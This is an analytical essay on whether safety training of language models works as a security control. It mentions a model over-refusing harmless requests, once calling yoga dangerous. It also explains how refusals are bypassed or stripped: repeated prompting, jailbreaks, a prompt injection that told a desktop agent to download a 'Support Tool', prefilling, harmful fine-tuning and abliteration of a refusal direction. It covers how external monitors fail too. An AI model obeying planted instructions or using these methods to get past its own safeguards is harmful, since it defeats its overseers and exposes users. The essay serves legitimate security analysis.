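# Should behavioral alignment training count as a security control?

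## What safety training does and what a security control is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it in several rounds. Safety training is the part of the later rounds that shapes how the model behaves. Refusal training is the part of safety training that teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as those that could help someone cause harm.

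Developers often list safety training among the measures that keep a model secure. Security engineers use a stricter term, "security control", for a safeguard prescribed to protect a system and meet stated security requirements. Anyone who approves or buys a system must decide whether safety training counts as one. The answer depends on how the training works and which attackers it has to stop.

### From pretraining to refusals

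Most of the effort goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a first stage of training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a second on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and a short third stage on long documents. For the version with 32 billion parameters, producing this base model took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, and all later training took about nine days.

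Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example conversations and adjust the model's weights (its learned parameters) to make the example replies more probable. Where an example contains a harmful request, the reply is a refusal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the Olmo recipe, with 2.1 million examples covering chat, mathematics, logic puzzles and more. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplied 10,957 of them.

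Reinforcement learning follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. The reward model saves labor, as Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain, because people cannot label every reply by hand. If an AI system supplies the judgments instead, the method becomes reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A common version of the objective is to maximize

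E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and replies. KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved since the start of this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that change. Developers include this penalty to keep the model close to its earlier version. The Olmo team used a shortcut called direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies without a reward model, and then used reinforcement learning with rewards such as automatic checks of an answer.

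The stages are not sharply separated. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for example, moves some of the safety work into pretraining. It reports that, before any fine-tuning, the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden behavior) was 9.89 percent for an ordinary base model and 1.01 percent for the best of its modified models.

Now take a single request, in which someone asks for working instructions to make a toxic gas at home. To a base model this is merely the start of a document. Some web pages that begin this way continue with an answer, some with more questions from the same forum, some with a moderator's warning, and the model gives each continuation a probability that reflects the text it learned from. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

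p(reply | request) = p(t₁ | request) · p(t₂ | request, t₁) · p(t₃ | request, t₁, t₂) · …

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of tokens that open a refusal, such as "I can't help", and after that opening the most likely continuation is more refusal. Reinforcement learning then changes the probabilities of whole replies. The toxic-gas instructions become improbable but remain possible, because the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities never assigns exactly zero. Discarding the least likely tokens during generation can remove some of these improbable outputs, but whoever runs the model chooses that setting.

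*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each published stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers. Each stage received the same harmful requests and replied once to each, and another model judged whether the reply gave substantive help. On the test set SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. The rate fell to 3.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning and was 3.9 percent for the final Instruct model. On a second test set, AILuminate, the figures were 35.4, 4.8 and 9.8 percent. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and the later stages reversed a little of it. The base model did not necessarily refuse the requests it answered safely, because off-topic replies also counted as safe.

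Researchers can also measure the probability of refusal directly from the model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports the probability that a reply would open with a refusal in five models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered it from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

The rate of unsafe answers can change even when nobody is attacking the model. Latif and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in four sizes of Qwen3 without changing the weights, and unsafe answers became more common at every size, in one case rising from 31.7 to 40.8 percent. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled one-off harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Developers also have to keep models from refusing harmless requests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra both for this and for handling unsafe requests safely, and reported improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on both.

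Training can make a model less likely to give harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful prompts, and WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity facts related to weapons of mass destruction. Between supervised fine-tuning and the finished 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the share of safe replies on HarmBench rose from 87.7 to 94.9 percent. The WMDP score also rose slightly, from 52.8 to 54.5 percent correct, where guessing among the four options would earn 25 percent. An exam on facts is a loose proxy for the ability to do damage, but the model did keep the knowledge tested while refusing more often.

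*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence on a different subject. It asked models survey questions about social values in the Middle East and North Africa and compared their answers with those of real respondents. Over the post-training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3 to 35.7 percent. The accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 0.599 to 0.667, where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average. Suppressing an internal feature that drives refusal brought out the withheld answers. This supports the view that safety training can make a model withhold knowledge without removing it, but the study tested social opinions, so it doesn't establish whether the same holds for weapons knowledge.

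Siddiqui and colleagues call this suppression, as opposed to removal, and hold that training on demonstrations and preferences mostly suppresses abilities. Their view fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which formats to use. *Represented but misread* (2026) qualifies this hypothesis with its finding that in some models, including a version of Olmo 3, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured the length of the program needed to get strong performance from a model on tasks such as mathematics and translation. This could be megabytes or gigabytes for a pretrained model, and less than a kilobyte after post-training. If the hypothesis is even roughly right,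 the process that adds refusals may therefore also make the underlying abilities easier to use for anyone who gets past them.

### What counts as a security control

The standard American catalog of security controls is Special Publication 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its use is mandatory for federal information systems. NIST's glossary entry *security control* gives the definition from the current, fifth revision: "safeguards or countermeasures prescribed for an information system or an organization", intended to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST finalized the latest update, release 5.2.0, in August 2025, according to its page *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*.

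Confidentiality means that people without permission cannot read the information, and integrity means that they cannot alter it. Availability means that the system works when its rightful users need it. In NIST's catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, controls serve requirements that come from laws, policies and the organization's needs. Organizations using the catalog should also ask what evidence supports their confidence that a control is effective. A measure with no requirement behind it and no evidence that it works does not meet these expectations.

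Engineers sort controls by when they act. In the scheme of NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a preventive control reduces or eliminates a weakness, a detective control warns of an attempted or successful attack, and a corrective control limits the consequences afterwards. (NIST adds deterrent controls, which discourage attackers, and compensating ones, which make up for a weakness in another control.) A separate distinction runs between technical controls, which machinery or software carries out, and administrative controls, which consist of rules and procedures that people follow. An ordinary office has all of these:

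| | Technical | Administrative |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | A door that opens only to a keycard | A rule that new staff get a keycard only after a background check |
| Detective | A camera in the server room | A monthly review of who still holds a card |
| Corrective | Software that restores damaged files from a backup | A written plan for canceling cards after a break-in |

If refusal training counts as a security control, it is a preventive technical one. A refusal does not alert anyone or repair damage unless the developer builds a system around it that does. The fact that the training only shapes behavior does not by itself disqualify it. NIST's catalog includes a family of controls called Awareness and Training, which covers teaching human staff, and staff also forget what they are taught. But an organization that teaches employees to spot fraudulent email normally filters email as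 well.

### Whom the safeguard protects

"Security" can mean protecting a system from intruders or protecting other people from misuse by the system's legitimate users. A bank's access controls do the first by keeping intruders out of its records. A chatbot that declines to write a fraudulent email does the second, because it protects the would-be recipients from a customer who is allowed to use the chatbot. If the refusal fails, nobody has stolen the model, changed its weights or taken it offline. The failure doesn't affect confidentiality or availability, and it fits the classic definition of a security failure only if "integrity" is stretched to mean "behaving as the developer intended".

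Researchers do not use "safety" and "security" consistently either. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose to divide the field by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. They list reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety tool, but they count tricking a model past its safety filters as a security problem. Under their scheme, safety training is a safety tool that often has to stop deliberate attacks.

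They illustrate this with an example from communications. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the recipient can detect errors caused by noise on the line. A checksum doesn't protect against an adversary, who can change the message and compute a new one. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. When nobody is attacking, the two methods' results look the same. Similarly, a low rate of harmful answers on ordinary test prompts doesn't show whether safety training would withstand an adversary. In 2024, *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* compared such training to the patching of older software, in which each fix blocks one method of attack but leaves similar ones open.

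Siddiqui and colleagues would separate alignment entirely from capability control. They say alignment depends on context, since a chemistry answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere. They use "capability control" to mean setting hard limits that must hold in any context and against people trying to break them. Many of the same training methods can serve both purposes, so a reader cannot tell from a method's name which standard a developer has tried to meet.

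### Four positions for an attacker

How much an attacker can change the probabilities set by safety training depends on their access. Attackers who have the weights can do the most, because they can retrain or edit the model on a private machine and run it without filters or logging. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a thief may obtain those of a closed one.

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model has less freedom than someone who has the weights. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and trains them further on examples the customer uploads. An attacker who uses this service can change the model's behavior without seeing the weights, but the developer can inspect the examples and test the resulting model.

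Most people can only send prompts, through a chat window or a programming interface. They can choose the request and try again as often as the developer allows, but they can't change the model's weights. Repetition alone can be enough to get a forbidden answer. If a request has a 1 percent chance of producing one on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

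The remaining attacker may never address the model directly. This person plants text in a web page, an email or a file and waits for an agent (a model with tools that let it act) to read it on someone else's behalf. Attackers who send prompts, fine-tune a model or hold its weights are the model's own users, and they harm outsiders. Planted text instead lets an outsider harm an honest user, by threatening the confidentiality and integrity, in the traditional sense, of that user's files and accounts.

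The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are often confused. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, objected that people kept using the term for something else, and set out the difference (Willison, 2024). A jailbreak tries to get past the safeguards built into the model itself. A prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted instructions from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else, and exploits that joining. Lin and colleagues, for instance, use "prompt injection" where an attacker makes a model bypass its safety filters, which may be a plain jailbreak by Willison's definitions.

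Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* gives a mild example of a jailbreak, in which a user wraps a question about making a forbidden substance in a hypothetical story about a controlled laboratory. The request itself is harmful, and the story disguises it. Willison describes a prompt injection that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated in 2024 against a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. Rehberger put up a web page with text telling the computer to download and launch a "Support Tool". A user might routinely give the same instruction. Refusal training teaches a model to recognize dangerous requests, but this one was dangerous because of who had written it. Models are poor at identifying who wrote a text. In 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarizes, they could not reliably distinguish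 their own privileged text from untrusted input.

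## Setting the bar a safeguard must meet

People who disagree about safety training often hold it to different standards. One standard, from military computing in the early 1970s, accepts a safeguard only if attackers can neither alter nor bypass it. The other, which organizations use for much of their everyday security, accepts any measure that lowers risk by a known amount. Safety training fails the military standard but can meet the risk-reduction standard, where the credit it deserves depends on how much it is measured to lower risk.

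### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Guards, locked rooms and protected lines kept outsiders out, but they couldn't stop a legitimate user who set out to read other people's files. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported that commercial systems had no adequate defense against such a user. Their designers had treated every violation as an accident, so the controls could contain mistakes but not deliberate attacks.

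Anderson and a panel of experts recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user running it has permission. The permissions form a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. A cell may allow reading but not writing, for example.

The mechanism must meet three conditions. It must be tamperproof, since an attacker who could alter it could make it approve anything. The system must invoke it on every access, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same conditions. It must be small enough for engineers to analyze and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for certifying that it works.

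Anderson applied these conditions to the Honeywell 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended. The operating system could not itself count as the monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson thought every other commercial system deserved similar criticism.

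NIST still lists a Reference Monitor control in its catalog, with the conditions in nearly the same words. The catalog has three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage. According to a third-party listing, myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, the Reference Monitor control is in none of them. Even in conventional computing, then, it is a standard for special cases.

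### Safety training against the three conditions

The Next Web's opinion article *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* applies the three 1972 conditions to a modern AI model and concludes that the model meets none of them. The overall conclusion is sound, but the model fails some conditions more clearly than others.

Whether safety training is tamperproof depends on the attacker's access. It has no protection against someone who has the weights, but someone who can only send prompts cannot change them. The Next Web counts the model as a failure here too, because a document the model reads can override its instructions. That is a serious weakness, but the attacker in this case gets a wrong decision from the safeguard without altering it.

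The condition that a safeguard always be invoked is harder to apply. The trained weights help produce every token, so in one sense the training is always at work. But Anderson required a check of each access against a list of permissions, and a model on its own performs no such separate check. Its tendency to refuse competes with its tendency to answer, and Latif and colleagues found that a setting such as step-by-step reasoning can shift the balance.

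Safety training fails most clearly on size. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times the number of instructions in GCOS III, which was too big to certify. Faster computers don't remove the difficulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects mathematical results on checking neural networks. For one common type, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. For an idealized version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, the memory required for verification can grow exponentially. A developer can test safety training on many thousands of prompts without establishing that it works on the rest.

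A safety classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests or outputs, has the same problem. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a reference monitor for an AI agent must sit outside the model, because rules in a prompt reach the model together with the untrusted text they are supposed to control. It adds that moving the check outside is not enough, because the check must also cover every path, and a second model acting as the monitor still reads text that the agent controls.

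A reference monitor also has a narrower job than safety training. It can look up whether an agent may open the payroll file, but no table lists the sentences about chemistry that a chatbot may write. A developer who wants to withhold dangerous answers therefore needs something that judges meaning. Classifiers and safety training both fail the 1972 conditions, so that failure isn't a reason to prefer a classifier for this job.

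### Staff training as a precedent

The same NIST catalog supports the risk-reduction standard. NIST describes a control's effectiveness as the extent to which it is correctly in place, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome, so effectiveness is a matter of degree. The catalog's closest parallel to safety training is awareness training for staff. myctrl.tools lists the main control of this kind, Literacy Training and Awareness, in the low, moderate and high baselines. *Awareness and Training*, from FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, also includes it.

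Trained employees still make mistakes. The catalog presents a well-trained workforce as part of defense in depth, which combines several safeguards so that none has to be sufficient alone, and as a supplement to tools that detect malicious software. If people who sometimes click on fraudulent links can be a security control, a model that sometimes answers dangerous requests would seem to qualify too. The strength of this precedent depends on what staff training achieves.

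The best evidence comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. For eight months, 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing email a month. In four randomly chosen groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or specific to the email. In a fifth group, the control, those who clicked saw only an error message.

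Averaged over all the emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made a much larger difference, as a few of the ten show:

| Subject of the simulated email | Control group: clicked | Four trained groups: clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.44% | 0.97–1.27% |
| Building evacuation | 11.67% | 8.25–9.32% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37–20.07% |
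| Vacation policy | 31.02% | 29.85–31.99% |

The medical center also required a yearly security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken it and whether they clicked. In the first month, 9.7 percent of employees clicked, and by the end of the eighth month, 56 percent had clicked at least once.

This is partly because few employees paid attention. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later. They may have been more careful to begin with, but employees who completed a static page showed no such improvement, which is some evidence against this.

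Other studies differ on the size and even the direction of the effect. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Daniele Lain and colleagues offered voluntary training to half the participants at a large company after they fell for a simulated email. In the group offered training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52 percent fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of regular simulations. But a fall over time is hard to attribute to training when some emails fool far more people than others. At the medical center, one email fooled 17 times as many people as another.

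A third large data set, from a university, suggests that the details of the training matter. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 staff. They estimated that clicking on one email and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that used emotional framing or explained how to report an email could largely eliminate this effect.

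The randomized trials therefore show that ordinary phishing training has a benefit close to zero, either slightly positive or slightly negative. It remains a listed control, but an organization that read these results would have little reason to credit it by lowering a risk estimate. Ho and colleagues suggest that money may be better spent on technical measures, such as physical login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site.

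A real improvement can provide almost no protection against an attacker with many targets. Suppose an email fools 10 percent of untrained employees and 8.3 percent of trained ones, and the attacker needs one click from any of 100 people. If each person decides independently, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997 percent, without the training and 1 − 0.917¹⁰⁰, or 99.98 percent, with it.

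### Where the comparison with employees fails

Safety training removed most of Olmo 3's unsafe answers in tests by Latif and colleagues, a far better result on raw numbers than phishing training achieved. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the test requests were plain, while the emails at the medical center were attempts to deceive. A fair comparison would need the model's results against people trying to get around its refusals.

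The comparison also fails because employees respond differently to the same trick, while all copies of a model have the same weights. Even the most successful email in the hospital trial failed with about seven recipients in ten, but a prompt that reliably gets a forbidden answer from one copy of a model will get it from the rest. Whoever finds the prompt can publish it, and others can then use it without any skill.

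Attackers can also practice on a model with less risk of detection than on a workforce. If someone sends a hundred fraudulent emails to an office, the first person to become suspicious may report it, which can warn everyone else. In the university data, staff reported 5.62 percent of the simulated emails. A refusal by itself warns nobody, and a model without memory of earlier conversations responds to the hundredth attempt as it would to the first. With an open-weight model, attackers can practice without the developer seeing any of their attempts.

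Some differences between models and people favor the model. A developer who learns of a bypass can retrain a hosted model and replace every copy at once, without having to persuade thousands of busy people to read new guidance. This only helps if the developer discovers the bypass and acts on it, and it doesn't fix copies that other people have already downloaded.

So the precedent supports counting safety training as a control. It offers little support for any particular estimate of how strong that control is, because the figures for staff are low and a model fails in a different pattern than staff do.

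### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2026), a NIST scientist, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no safeguard can stop every attack on AI systems that take prompts. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

The argument begins with a policy Π, an organization's decision about which prompts are unacceptable. Γ is the set of prompts that the policy blocks. The safeguards appear as a checker C, which receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. It returns 1 if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement T such that

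C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

Vassilev first shows that Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would contain a longest prompt. Adding a harmless sentence to the start of that prompt, with an instruction to ignore the sentence, would produce a longer prompt that the policy should also block.

The next step follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. For a given number n, let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many of the prompts in it.

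Suppose the checker could verify a proof of T for one of them. A program could then go through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, from shorter to longer, until the checker accepts a proof, and output the prompt that proof is about. The program needs a fixed part plus about log₂ n bits to write down the number n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This contradiction means the checker never accepts such a proof, although T is true for infinitely many prompts.

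Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, their context window, and Vassilev gives a second theorem for this finite case. In principle, a finite set of prompts allows a complete list of verdicts, so the obstacle here is practical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, too many to list or test.

Vassilev concludes from these theorems that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not establish this. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, whereas a filter has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden. A filter can block a prompt without any information about such programs. The argument also assumes that one can list the prompts in Γ, which the policy blocks by definition. A rule that refuses every prompt is finite too, and no harmful prompt gets past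 it. A proof that bypasses must exist would also have to require that the system stay useful.

Another impossibility result makes that trade-off explicit. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never take a certain action, which the paper pictures as opening a safe. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is true. To certify every harmless program of this kind, the gatekeeper would need a method for telling which computations never end, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such method exists.

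Watching a program will eventually reveal any violation of this rule, but no amount of watching can clear every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules n bits long must leave out some acceptable program of about n bits. A gatekeeper can keep out every forbidden program, but only by turning away some harmless ones too. Language filters face a similar choice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes research in which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that fixed policies either let through attacks that manipulate context or block legitimate requests.

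Both proofs concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty came from programs built to cause it and was not typical of the rest. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing a prompt. Neither theorem establishes whether an existing bypass would take five minutes or a thousand years to find.

It is reasonable to demand completeness from a mechanism that looks up permissions in a table, but not from one that must judge the meaning of any possible text while remaining useful. This applies to both safety training and separate filters. Buyers should not reject safety training merely because some bypass must exist, and developers should not describe it as though it had none.

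### Whether the proof covers limits on access

Some safeguards restrict what a system can reach and do not judge the prompt. For instance, an agent may have no password for the payroll database or may run on a computer with no network connection. Commentators disagree about whether Vassilev's result applies to these safeguards.

His own remarks suggest that it does. In a June 2026 news release, NIST quotes him as saying that some prompt can always potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure that you have built around your AI system". Cohen and Fogel (2026) disagree in *The Fable Recall Puts the Spotlight in the Wrong Place*, written after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5. They work for Pillar, an AI security company, and say the proof covers a model and its guardrails in isolation, not controls on what the model can reach.

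The paper's definitions favor Vassilev's broad reading. His list of guardrails includes alignment tuning and safety classifiers, but also access based on a user's role, approval steps before an action, and protections for networks and cloud systems. The theorems cover much less. They concern a checker of statements about prompts, and the paper considers only attacks through the prompt interface. Withholding a password from a system requires no judgment about a prompt, and no wording can make the system supply a password it does not have. Cohen and Fogel are therefore right that the theorems do not cover such limits, even though the paper calls them guardrails.

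*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) describes a monitor outside the model that checks each action an agent proposes and allows only those that satisfy a written contract. The paper proves that if the monitor intercepts every action and interprets each one correctly, the resulting sequence of actions always satisfies the contract, whatever the model proposes.

This guarantee is only as good as the contract. An agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong email. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes another external monitor, explains that whether an action is authorized often depends on what the user intended and on where the instruction came from, which a monitor can only estimate. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will therefore either allow some unauthorized actions or refuse some authorized ones. Limits on access rule out whole classes of harm, but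 somebody or something still has to judge which permitted actions are appropriate.

### Making attacks cost too much

Vassilev proposes an economic standard for safeguards that cannot be complete. He says in the NIST release that the aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constant work by red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and continuous updates to block what they find. He expects some attacks to succeed, so he also wants organizations to limit the damage and recover quickly. The idea behind this standard is old in computer security. *Protection of Information*, a summary of design principles, calls it the work factor and describes security as making a break-in costly enough to deter intruders.

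This standard allows a rough calculation. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the expected cost of one success is

c / q

If each attempt costs one cent and succeeds 1 percent of the time, a forbidden answer costs the attacker a dollar on average. At a success rate of one in a million, it costs $10,000, which would discourage a prankster but not a criminal gang expecting a large profit. Attackers learn from their failures, so they will usually pay less than these averages.

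Bypassing a safeguard also becomes much easier after the first success. A team might spend months finding a prompt that works, but anyone who obtains it can reuse it with almost no effort until the developer responds. The relevant measure is then how hard it is to obtain a known bypass, and only fast detection and repair can make an attack harder again. Vassilev compares undiscovered bypasses to zero-day exploits, which use flaws in ordinary software that only the attacker knows about. Finding and using those flaws has often taken the resources of a government. He adds that AI systems are harder to protect against such attacks because their input is human language, which offers practically endless ways to disguise a request.

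Nobody can tell from a system's design what resources an attack would take, so someone has to try attacking it. In 1972, Anderson was already skeptical of such tests by military red teams, then called "tiger teams". The results depend heavily on the team's skill, and fixing the flaws it finds does not show that it found them all. If the team fails, the system's security remains unknown, though no known team had failed at the time. A successful attack therefore sets an upper limit on the resources needed, because an equally skilled team could repeat it with the same amount or less. A failed attack shows that a particular team fell short with the budget it had, but a better team might still succeed.

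### Five questions about any safeguard

Whichever standard a buyer prefers, the answers to these questions determine how much credit a safeguard deserves:

1. Against whom? The answer should specify the attacker's access, skill and budget, because a safeguard that stops a bored teenager may not slow down a foreign government.
2. Can that attacker alter the safeguard? For safety training this mostly comes down to who can change the weights. For a filter, it depends on who controls the computer that runs it.
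3. Does it act every time? A filter on a company's chat window does nothing for requests that arrive through an unfiltered programming interface.
4. Has anyone measured its strength? The useful evidence comes from capable people trying to defeat the safeguard, with results for the same system without it, just as the hospital trial needed a group with no training.
5. Does anyone notice and repair a failure? The developer should be able to say who receives the warning, how long a fix takes and which copies of the model the fix will reach.

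## When the attacker can alter the model

A person who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals directly instead of searching for a prompt that gets past them. Researchers call this tampering, and it includes further training, direct edits to the weights, and changes to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Tampering takes little compute and usually leaves most of the model's knowledge and skill in place, partly because safety training changes the opening of a reply much more than the rest of it.

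### The first few words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, open-weight models from Meta and Google, with their base models. They gave both versions harmful requests with the harmful answers already written out, then measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of the answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

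The same study also tested base models, which have had no safety training, by making them start every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama 2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. Safety training can therefore get most of its measured benefit just by making that opening likely.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example replies don't write ones that begin with bomb instructions and then stop. In reinforcement learning, developers score replies that the model produces, and once it has learned to refuse at the start, it rarely produces a harmful opening for them to penalize.

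Anyone who runs the model can exploit this by writing the first words of its reply, a technique called prefilling. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to more than 50 percent.

Fine-tuning changes the opening permanently. For each token of an example answer, the training procedure computes a loss,

−log p(token | request and earlier tokens)

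and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose a safety-trained model gives the word "Sure" a probability of 0.001 as the start of a reply to a harmful request, and gives a word in the middle of the harmful answer a probability of 0.5. The loss is about 6.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so the early training steps mostly change the opening. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with answers. Its attack success rate began at 1.5 percent and reached 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

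Developers can make safety training affect more of a reply. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which made the model more robust to several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization. The gain persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the models resisted prefilling better. These methods help against an attacker who controls only the start of a reply, but they help less against one who has the weights and can continue training until the later tokens change too.

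A model can also detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harmfulness strengthens as a harmful reply continues, and is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A company that hosts a model could use this signal to stop a reply midway, but a person running their own copy would have no reason to.

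### A direction that carries refusal

As a model reads a request, each layer updates a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token. Researchers have found that some directions in this vector space correspond to concepts such as sentiment or truth. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal. They averaged a model's vectors over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. They did this at several points in the model and kept the direction that best controlled refusal.

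If r̂ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and x is an activation, this formula removes the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The product r̂ · x measures how far x points along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that much of r̂ from x. In two dimensions, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so removing one leaves nearly all the other information intact.

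Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it caused models to refuse harmless requests, and one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals, though it may represent something broader, such as danger.

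An attacker can also build the same subtraction into the weights, an edit known as abliteration, so that the model never produces the direction. This requires no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. After the edit, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, down from 79.9 percent, and 90.8 percent on school mathematics problems, down from 91.2. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 2.3 points, perhaps because the questions touch on subjects such as conspiracy theories that a model might otherwise refuse to discuss.

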